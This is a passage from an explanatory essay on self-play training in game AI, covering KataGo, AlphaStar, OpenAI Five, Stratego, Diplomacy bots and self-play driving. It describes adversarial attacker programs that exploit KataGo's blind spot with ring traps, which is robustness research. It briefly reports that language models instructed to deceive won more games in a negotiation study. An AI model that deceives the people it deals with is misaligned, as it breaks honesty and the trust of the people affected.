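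Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. A small part of it responded very differently to a position containing a ring than to the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. Training KataGo on ring positions changed how that part responded. These results link the mistake to rings, but they don't show that the network counts the way Wu suggests.

Self-play is bad at correcting such an error because both players share it. To discover the trap, one side would have to play dozens of moves that the network rates poorly, heading for a position that it evaluates as lost. Tree search gives these moves few simulations and uses the same faulty value estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. Only the final results of games in which one side captures a ring could correct the estimates, and KataGo's self-play produced too few of those games.

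### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at the game, beat it by 65.5 points and then by 36.5. The attacker predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of him would have prevented the losses. Wang beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat Wang. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle, at a level of play where Czarnecki and colleagues' argument suggested such cycles should have mostly disappeared.

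People can also copy the trap. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, the team's record of these matches, Pelrine won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on the KGS server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would normally never lose. Others have since used the trap against several other leading programs. The mistake therefore isn't limited to one network, and people can exploit it without access to the program's internals.

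### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began patching KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which the trap was already under way. This soon stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against patched networks, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 simulations per move.

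Several of the same researchers then tested defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They first attacked later versions of Wu's patched KataGo, which had by then trained on many more ring positions, including some from the newest attacks. A new attacker using a larger, more elongated ring still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version running 65,536 simulations per move.

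They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring of stones. Go forbids a player from repeating an earlier position of the whole board. One attacker got KataGo to give away two stones, apparently because KataGo didn't account for this rule, which made it illegal to take one back. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, though deeper search made the attack less effective. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids, but it still hadn't learned when the rule mattered.

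The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker that hadn't taken part in the arms race won 81% at 512 simulations, using less than 5% of the computing that went into KataGo. But its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence did make KataGo harder to beat.

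For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, like AlphaGo Zero's, and its reliance on local patterns could explain why it misjudges large rings. The new program reached roughly top professional strength with deep search, yet an attacker using rings won 78% of its games at 65,536 simulations. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues name self-play itself as a likely remaining cause.

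*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network with a mixed design judges rings better than a conventional one. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Given the 2024 results, the new design is unlikely to have removed the weakness by itself.

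### Correct results, missing positions

Every result in KataGo's training data is correct under its rules, and its volunteers have generated more than 95 million games in the current run alone. KataGo failed because those games left out positions it needed to learn from. Its own play determines which positions it trains on, and as it improves, it stops producing positions that it rates as pointless. If those ratings are wrong, more games of the same kind won't help much.

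Wu notes that large rings are rare in professional play too, so a program trained on professional games could easily have the same blind spot. The case is therefore weak evidence for keeping human demonstrations. People instead contributed the starting positions for practice, which belong with tasks in the list of human inputs. People also seem to need much less of this practice themselves. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu observes that people usually grasp the idea of a ring after a few examples, while the network needs examples of very many variations.

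Defenders of self-play can reply that KataGo is still superhuman in any ordinary sense. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that this put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game. He avoided fights and won by 11.5, so KataGo made up seven points on him with 20 seconds per move. The rings do very little harm to anyone using KataGo to analyse normal games.

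They can also point out that the holes can be repaired once found. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, though he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Finding holes doesn't require human games either, because the attackers found theirs by playing. But it takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a way of producing varied attacks with less computing might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

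A program can also train against a population of different opponents, as DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar did. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods of this kind in another two-player game. These methods generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but an opponent trained specifically to beat them still won more than half its games against every one.

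A blind spot matters more when someone is looking for it. A program that defends computer networks faces attackers who will search for its mistakes and repeat whatever works, so a high average success rate offers little protection. A program that designs batteries has no such opponents, though it may still miss a good design that its training never explored. In Go, the exact rules let researchers find blind spots by playing millions of games and confirm each one by counting the score. Without an exact simulator, they would have to do much of that searching in the real world.

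## StarCraft, Dota and Stratego

StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego have an exact simulator and a clear winner, as Go does, but each player sees only part of the position. The two video games also involve thousands of decisions, each with far more options than a move in Go. Self-play programs have reached a very high level in all three games. They learned Stratego from wins and losses alone but had more help from people in the video games. Hidden information explains little of this difference, since all three games have it.

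### AlphaStar's human replays

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. They play in real time and see only the areas near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10²⁶. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

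DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players.

AlphaStar then went through reinforcement learning, with the same win-or-loss reward as AlphaGo. To keep it close to human play, the team penalized it whenever its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitating network. In some games, they also gave it a bonus for following a plan from a randomly chosen human game, such as the first 20 buildings and units the player made. AlphaStar therefore kept practising a wide range of human strategies instead of settling on one.

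Because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in cycles, the team drew AlphaStar's opponents from a league. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and against frozen earlier versions, mostly those they found hardest to beat. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, much as Wang and colleagues' attacker later did with KataGo, but the main agents could learn from their losses. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. The exploiters also depended on human data, since the team regularly reset them to the network that imitated human players so that they would start their search again. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 frozen players.

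The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server, which is a very high level but not a superhuman one. Its rating with its best race was 6,275, slightly below the 6,336 of Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the AlphaStar team. Its opponents also didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had no chance to study it for weaknesses.

### Removing the human data

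The team measured how much the human data mattered by training versions of AlphaStar with less of it. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418, and its "elite" one scores 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
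| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with plans from human games as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar ended up far below the easiest built-in opponent. These were small experiments on one map, with one pairing of races and limited training, so a longer run might have done better. But there is no sign that this version was about to overtake the one trained on human data, as AlphaGo Zero had overtaken its human-trained counterpart.

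Starting from human play was not enough either. Reinforcement learning from the imitating network gained only 84 rating points over imitation alone, and penalizing the agent for drifting from that network added another 380. AlphaStar evidently needed human games throughout its training to keep it trying what people try. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the rating further, from 1,540 to 1,824.

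### Why random exploration fails

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the system has tried it. In Go, even two players who place stones at random will finish with one of them ahead, so every game has a winner and the value estimate can start improving at once. To win at StarCraft, a player must find the enemy's base and destroy every building in it, which a player acting at random will hardly ever do.

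If a first win takes ten correct choices in a row, and a random player makes each with probability 1 in 100, the player will win about once in 10²⁰ games. More computing power doesn't help much when the odds are this bad. A real StarCraft victory takes many more than ten choices, although there are also many ways to win.

Exploration remains difficult after a program has learned to win. Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that already fights well with ground units. If it spends resources on aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose games it would otherwise have won, so training makes it build aircraft less often. It would learn that aircraft are worth having only if, by chance, it built them and used them skilfully over thousands of steps. KataGo's self-play missed the ring trap for a similar reason.

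Training on human replays avoids both difficulties. A network that imitates people already attacks enemy bases and flies aircraft tolerably well, so reinforcement learning has something to improve. As Vinyals and colleagues point out, this works only in domains with many human demonstrations.

### OpenAI Five's designed reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight each other, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program built by OpenAI. It made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, each time choosing from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 options, depending on the hero.

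OpenAI Five had no human games to imitate. It started from random parameters and played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. (That counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, often because it was losing.)

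The team put human knowledge into the reward instead. It is very hard to work out which of the 20,000 decisions before the result mattered, so the team also rewarded intermediate achievements, a technique called reward shaping. Winning earned each hero 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and each unit of gold gained earned 0.006. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 for every second it spent in the wrong lane of the map. The team reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play, to stop the eventful late game from dominating.

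The team chose these numbers at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota, and made only small changes afterwards. A list like this contains much of what a beginner would learn by watching experts, such as that gold is useful and that enemy buildings are worth attacking. A few people who knew the game wrote the list, whereas AlphaStar was trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded games.

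OpenAI also simplified the game. Its program could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve. Those are long-term plans much like the order in which a StarCraft player puts up buildings, so the scripts handled one of the parts of the game that would have been hardest to explore. (To vary the purchases in training, OpenAI used statistics on what people usually buy for each hero. This was the only place where data from human games came in.)

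The program learned from about two million time steps every two seconds. Each step covered 0.133 seconds of the game, so it trained on about a day and a half of Dota every second, and on tens of thousands of years of play over 180 days. Updating the network took about 6.7 × 10²² operations, not counting the computing needed to play the games. OpenAI later used the finished code to train a second version from scratch, which took a fifth as much computing and beat the first version in over 98% of games.

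### Dota with only wins and losses

Berner and colleagues also tried a small run without the designed reward, in which only winning and losing counted. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written bot scores 100. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games, so this version was far better than the bot. But it learned much more slowly than with the designed reward and played the early game worse. The second full-scale version had passed 250 by the sixth week of training, and the small run can't show whether rewarding only wins and losses would eventually have reached that level.

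Even so, this is much better than AlphaStar did without human data. Part of the reason may be that Dota moves towards a result by itself. Computer-controlled soldiers march on both bases throughout the game, and every hero can fight from the start, whereas a StarCraft player has to build an army first. The scripts for buying items presumably helped too.

Exploration was still a problem in Dota. When OpenAI let the network control an action that scripts had handled before, the network sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never discovered the few situations where it was useful. OpenAI therefore introduced such actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games.

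### Stratego's hidden pieces

Stratego resembles chess with concealed pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent can see where each piece stands but not what it is until it fights another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, where programs had already beaten top professionals.

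AlphaZero's tree search doesn't work here, because it has to start from a known position. The value of a move also depends on what the opponent will infer from it. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, the opponent will learn to run from every attack, and bluffing with weak pieces starts to work. Once bluffing is common, the opponent does better to stand and fight. A good player therefore has to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, and plain self-play tends to cycle between these strategies.

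In 2022 DeepMind presented DeepNash, which learned Stratego from scratch by self-play. Its training algorithm made the policy settle near an unexploitable strategy instead of circling it. Without searching ahead, DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, though the best human players remained stronger.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, overtook them with a program called Ataraxos. It also began from random play, with one network learning to arrange the pieces and another learning to move them. To prevent cycling, the team penalised the movement network for straying too far from random moves. They started with a strong penalty and gradually relaxed it while making each update to the network smaller. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, but it pulled the program towards human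 play.

Ataraxos can search ahead because it has a third network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained this network on self-play games, where the identity of every piece is available. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to generate many plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It tests candidate moves against these arrangements, with the network that chooses moves playing both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the value estimates of the resulting positions. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. The whole process takes about 1.3 seconds.

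The main training run took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and covered 163 million games. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. DeepNash's training cost about 500 times as much and used 30 times as many games. Some of the saving came from better learning methods, and some from a custom simulator designed to process about 10 million moves a second.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games were spread over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. At a demonstration during the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These sixty games are a much lighter test than the attackers Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo, so Ataraxos may well have weaknesses nobody has found. But it is clearly superhuman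 in ordinary play, and it learned without any human games.

### Making the first win easier to find

Stratego shows that hidden information alone does not explain AlphaStar's failure without human data. Generals.io offers a closer comparison with StarCraft. It is a simple real-time strategy game in which two players spread their armies across a grid, seeing only the squares next to their own, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play it without demonstrations, intermediate rewards or a league.

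On the full-sized map this failed at first, because a random player captures the enemy base so rarely that the program had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers solved the problem by starting training with the bases two to six steps apart, where random moves often succeed. Each time the program could beat a random opponent in at least 60% of games, they moved the bases further apart, up to the normal distance of 17 steps or more. The program thus learned the end of the game first, as in the counter game.

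After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the program beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. An earlier program by two of the same researchers had used expert replays, intermediate rewards and a population of opponents, but had only reached the top 25. So in this game an easier starting position could replace demonstrations, though people still contributed by supplying a series of tasks.

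It is unclear whether the same technique would work in StarCraft. A Generals.io player has at most about 4,800 options per turn and no technology to develop. If the bases in StarCraft were very close together, a program could win with its first few soldiers and would gain nothing by building aircraft. Someone with knowledge of the game would have to design further tasks in which aircraft were useful.

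These games differ in how likely an untrained program is to earn a reward. Random play in Go always produces a winner, and in Stratego random moves at least bring pieces into battle, so self-play can begin from scratch. In the other three games, people made the first rewards easier to reach by supplying replays, awarding points for intermediate achievements or placing bases close together. Open domains are probably more like StarCraft, since random actions will almost never produce a working drug or a sound proof. A language model doesn't start from random actions, however, because pretraining on human text has already made some of its first attempts plausible.

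## Diplomacy, where self-play meets human players

Go, StarCraft, Dota and Stratego are all contests between two sides, so a program never needs an opponent's cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, and hardly anyone wins without allies. Researchers at Meta trained a Diplomacy program through self-play alone, and it did very well among copies of itself but poorly among people.

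The board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by controlling 18 centres. On every turn the players negotiate in private, then all reveal their written orders at once. Promises aren't binding. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so dislodging a defender takes support, often from a neighbouring player. In no-press Diplomacy, a variant, the players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

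When a game ends in a draw, the players divide one point in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh each, or 14.3%. The scores always add up to 100%, which makes the game zero-sum, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. The minimax guarantee of two-player zero-sum games therefore doesn't hold, because no strategy can secure a seventh of the points for a player the other six have decided to eliminate.

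### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each keeps to their own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and score +1 each. Otherwise they collide and score −1 each. When a share x of the other drivers keeps left, a driver who keeps left scores x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 on average, and one who keeps right scores 1 − 2x. Keeping left is therefore better whenever x is above one half.

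If 51% of a population of learners start out keeping left, self-play will push everyone towards keeping left, and if only 49% do, everyone will end up on the right. Both outcomes are stable and earn the maximum reward. But a program from the first population will crash into every driver it meets in France, and longer training would only make it keep left more reliably. It can't work out which side the French drive on, however much computing it uses, because the rules of the game don't determine that.

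In Diplomacy, a strategy that works in self-play can easily fail with other players. This can't happen with a minimax strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, because such a strategy is safe against every opponent. When two allies in Diplomacy move against a third player, one must attack and the other support, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Either ally can be the attacker, as long as both expect the same arrangement. With ten such conventions, each equally likely to go either way, two separately trained programs would agree on all of them about once in a thousand times.

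This problem does not arise in every game with more than two players. Self-play also produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, possibly because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

### Self-play from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, which started from random parameters and used no human games. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but because Diplomacy players move simultaneously, DORA replaced tree search with a procedure that looks one turn ahead for an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so DORA compared only a small selection, which it improved by altering the orders of neighbouring units.

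The team first tried a two-player variant, France against Austria, on the same map. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand, but it still averaged 87% against them over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. (Like KataGo, it had weaknesses people hadn't found, and an attacker trained against it won 90.5% of the time.) The enormous number of actions evidently didn't prevent it from learning without human data.

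The results were different in the seven-player game, where the team played one copy of a program against six copies of another. The programs included SearchBot, an earlier one based on human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
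| Self-play program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A single SearchBot did very badly against copies of DORA, but a single DORA also scored below an equal share against copies of SearchBot. Two DORA runs that used the same method with different random seeds each did badly against copies of the other, as would be expected if each run had settled on its own conventions.

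Conventions are probably only part of the explanation. Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed some of DORA's games against people without knowing which program was playing. They criticised its cooperation, and one noted that it failed to allow for human vindictiveness. But they also found tactical errors, including "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone".

### Staying close to human play

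The team's remedy was to keep self-play but penalise the program for departing from human behaviour. The method, called piKL, assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the expected reward when the other players use policies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is a network trained to imitate people. λ sets the size of the penalty for distance (KL) from that network. For fixed behaviour by the others, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

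τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the moves have expected rewards of 0.10 and 0.20. With λ at 1, the program plays the better move, B, 22% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it does so 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 almost always. If two moves earn the same reward, as the two sides of the road do when everyone agrees, the human model decides between them.

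AlphaStar had a similar penalty, mainly to help it explore. In Diplomacy, the penalty keeps the program's expectations of other players realistic.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used an extended version to train a program called Diplodocus (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Its human model learned from about 46,000 online games, but only from the moves of the better half of the players. When Diplodocus looks ahead, it draws each player's λ at random from a range of values, since some people play more conventionally than others. It then chooses its own move with a very low λ, so it can predict human behaviour from others without being confined to it.

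The researchers also tested two simpler ways of using human games. One program started self-play from the imitating network but had no penalty for departing from it, and it drifted away from human play. Another, BRBot, learned the best reply to the imitating network. It came to rely too much on that network's mistakes, since people blunder less than the network does. In games among a mixed population of programs, the first program scored 15% and BRBot 18%, while the better version of Diplodocus scored 29%.

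The team then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was present but not which player it was. These are the leading results, and DORA's, among the 43 participants who played at least five games:

| Rank | Player | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Best-ranked human | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
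| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 6 | BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training kept their play close to human play. The error margins are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

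Although Diplodocus imitated people, it also used strategies that they had not. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects observations from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with the Meta team. Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, with a fleet, and once abandoned England's entire homeland before retaking it and finishing in a very strong position. Zijlstra has since adopted some of its ideas, but not the full German opening, which feels too risky to him.

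### Cicero and conversation

In the full game players also talk, and a program that learned to communicate by self-play would almost certainly not invent English. Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, learned to talk from human conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*) obtained 125,261 online games, 40,408 of them with dialogue, containing 12.9 million messages in all. They took a language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further to write messages like those.

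A model that only imitates messages has no plan, so the team connected it to a planner. Cicero first predicts what everyone will do, using piKL with a human model that takes account of the conversation so far. It then chooses an action for itself and one for the player it is talking to. For the other player, it picks whichever plausible action helps Cicero most. The language model receives this pair of actions, called an intent, and writes a message to match. If the intent has Italy supporting Cicero's attack, for example, the message might ask Italy for that support. Other models then filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much. Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message.

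The team taught the language model to follow intents by labelling the human messages with them. A separate model produced these labels by estimating what the two players would have done if the conversation had stopped at each message. In 126 test situations, experts rated 37% of the resulting model's messages as notably high quality, compared with 21% for a model that saw neither the board nor an intent.

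The team still trained the planner through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. Simulating conversations in the self-play games would have taken too much compute, so the team left them out. The model of human behaviour already reflected the effects of conversation, because it had learned from the moves people made after they talked.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who had not been told it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have hidden some of Cicero's mistakes. Cicero planned its messages around the current turn's actions, without modeling how those messages might affect its relationships with other players later in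 the game.

It's not clear how much conversation contributed to Cicero's success. A 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), attributed that success mainly to better strategy. Still, Cicero had to communicate well enough for people to work with it.

### Language models at the table

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without training on Diplomacy games. Duffy and colleagues gave a range of them a written description of the board and the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small language model. Larger models generally did better, although the game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders. When the small model itself played France, rewriting the instructions to encourage attacks raised its record from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. None of these games involved human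 players, so they didn't test whether the models would cooperate well with people.

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model that beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with 1.5% as much training data, a share they estimated from computing use. Human play still shaped what the model learned, because its training examples came from a program that imitated people and was improved with piKL. The result therefore doesn't show that the need for human data is disappearing.

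For *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a four-player conquest game with private, non-binding negotiations, and ran 82 games with one person and three language models in each. The people won 41.5% of them. When language models played from the same starting positions as the people, a mixture of six models won 22.0% and the strongest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. Gemini had no special training for the game. However, its result came from games against other language models, and the people were students and faculty at one university, not experts at the game.

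The people also bargained differently, making 0.063 promises of military support per deal, while the mixture of models made 0.382. Instructing the models to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7% in a larger set of games. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models and people use different tactics, and that fine-tuning on human games makes the models' tactics more like people's. It did not test whether this helps the models win.

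### A simulator with people in it

DORA had an exact simulator of the board, so it could calculate the result of any set of orders, but not which orders people would give. The same limit applies in business, politics and military strategy, where the rest of the situation usually can't be simulated exactly either. A company setting a price needs to know how customers and competitors will react. A party negotiating a coalition needs to know which promises its partners will believe. Two armies in battle may come close to a zero-sum game, but their governments may share an interest in avoiding a nuclear war, and each must guess how the other will interpret a threat.

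Simulated people could fill this gap only if they behaved like real ones. *TradeWar* (2026) describes a simulated trade negotiation between language models and says it is not meant to be used for real policy recommendations.

Diplomacy is also unusually easy to collect data on, since thousands of people have played it on the same map under the same rules. Nobody has records of 46,000 attempts at the same merger or peace treaty. People also change their behaviour in response to a successful strategy, as Zijlstra did, so a model of their past behaviour gradually becomes less accurate.

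Optimists can reply that a modest amount of human data may be enough. Diplodocus used about a twentieth as many human games as AlphaStar and still found strategies that experts hadn't considered. It needed the games to learn what to expect from people, which may take far less data than learning all its skill from human play. Some social behaviour doesn't require human data. Dharna and colleagues describe programs that took account of how their opponents learn and so rediscovered tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

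Language models may already have much of the necessary knowledge about people from pretraining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warmth, dominance and planning, familiar ideas from research on human negotiation, still mattered. Models learn this knowledge from existing text, so it doesn't depend on new text. But general knowledge doesn't guarantee good predictions about a particular rival or a situation nobody has faced before.

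Practising with people would correct such predictions, but only as fast as people can play. Cicero's 40 games took 72 hours. Matching the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run would require 29 million human opponents if all the games were played at once.

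## Driving and learned simulators

DORA had an exact simulator of the board in Diplomacy, but exact simulators are rare outside games. For example, a car on a wet road may slide further than a program predicts. Without an exact simulator, applying AlphaZero's method means training in an approximate one or having the system learn its own.

### MuZero learns the game by playing it

DeepMind's MuZero plans ahead without the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside AlphaZero's search with three learned functions:

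s₀ = h(board)

(r, s₁) = g(s₀, a)

(p, v) = f(s₁)

The representation function, h, turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, the hidden state s₀. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move, a, and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next hidden state. The prediction function, f, gives move probabilities and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board. The search applies g twenty times to look twenty moves ahead.

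In training, the program takes a position from a game it has played and feeds g the five moves that came next. After each move, it compares its predicted rewards and values with what happened in the game, and its move probabilities with those the search produced at that point. It then adjusts all three functions together. The hidden state need not resemble a board. In the counter game, the remainder after dividing the heap by three determines who is winning and how many counters to take, so a learned model could omit the heap's size and still choose the right moves.

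MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games from screen pixels. On a scale where a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program.

In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move, presumably because the learned model's predictions were less accurate than in Go.

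MuZero worked without the rules only while looking ahead. The real game still supplied the legal moves at the start of each search and determined what happened after every move MuZero actually played. The Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and reached a median human-normalized score of 731%. MuZero learned about each game only by playing it, which is practical for Atari but would not be for surgery.

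### 1.6 billion kilometres without a human driver

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator that researchers at Apple wrote themselves. It represents road users as moving boxes on a map. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one neural network controls all the road users. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. It took under ten days on eight graphics chips and cost less than $8,000.

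The network started from random parameters and never trained on a recording of human driving. People supplied eight maps with 136 km of road, the equations for how vehicles move, and a reward with these main parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to −3, and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | 0 to −3 |
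| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or turning too hard | 0 to −0.1 for each comfort limit broken |

Smaller terms reward a driver for moving forwards, staying near the centre of the lane and following its direction, and penalise reversing and wasting time. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each driver, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver is given its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to cope with unpredictable neighbours. For testing, the team can choose weights that produce a careful driver.

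This reward covers much of what a driving instructor teaches, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it minimalistic. It also determines which side of the road the agents use, because the map gives every lane a direction and the reward favours following it. Self-play alone would have left that choice to chance. This matters because, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out, most successes of self-play came in zero-sum or similar games, and driving is probably not one.

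The designers also had to anticipate ways that training could teach the wrong behavior. They capped red lights at ten seconds in training, since a program that gives more weight to early rewards than late ones might learn to run a long red light. They made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. They also watched videos of crashes to find out which ones were caused by bugs in the simulator.

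The team then tested one network on three outside benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (hand-designed scenarios) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (scenes from recorded traffic) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (scenes from recorded traffic) | 99.2 | 94.3 |

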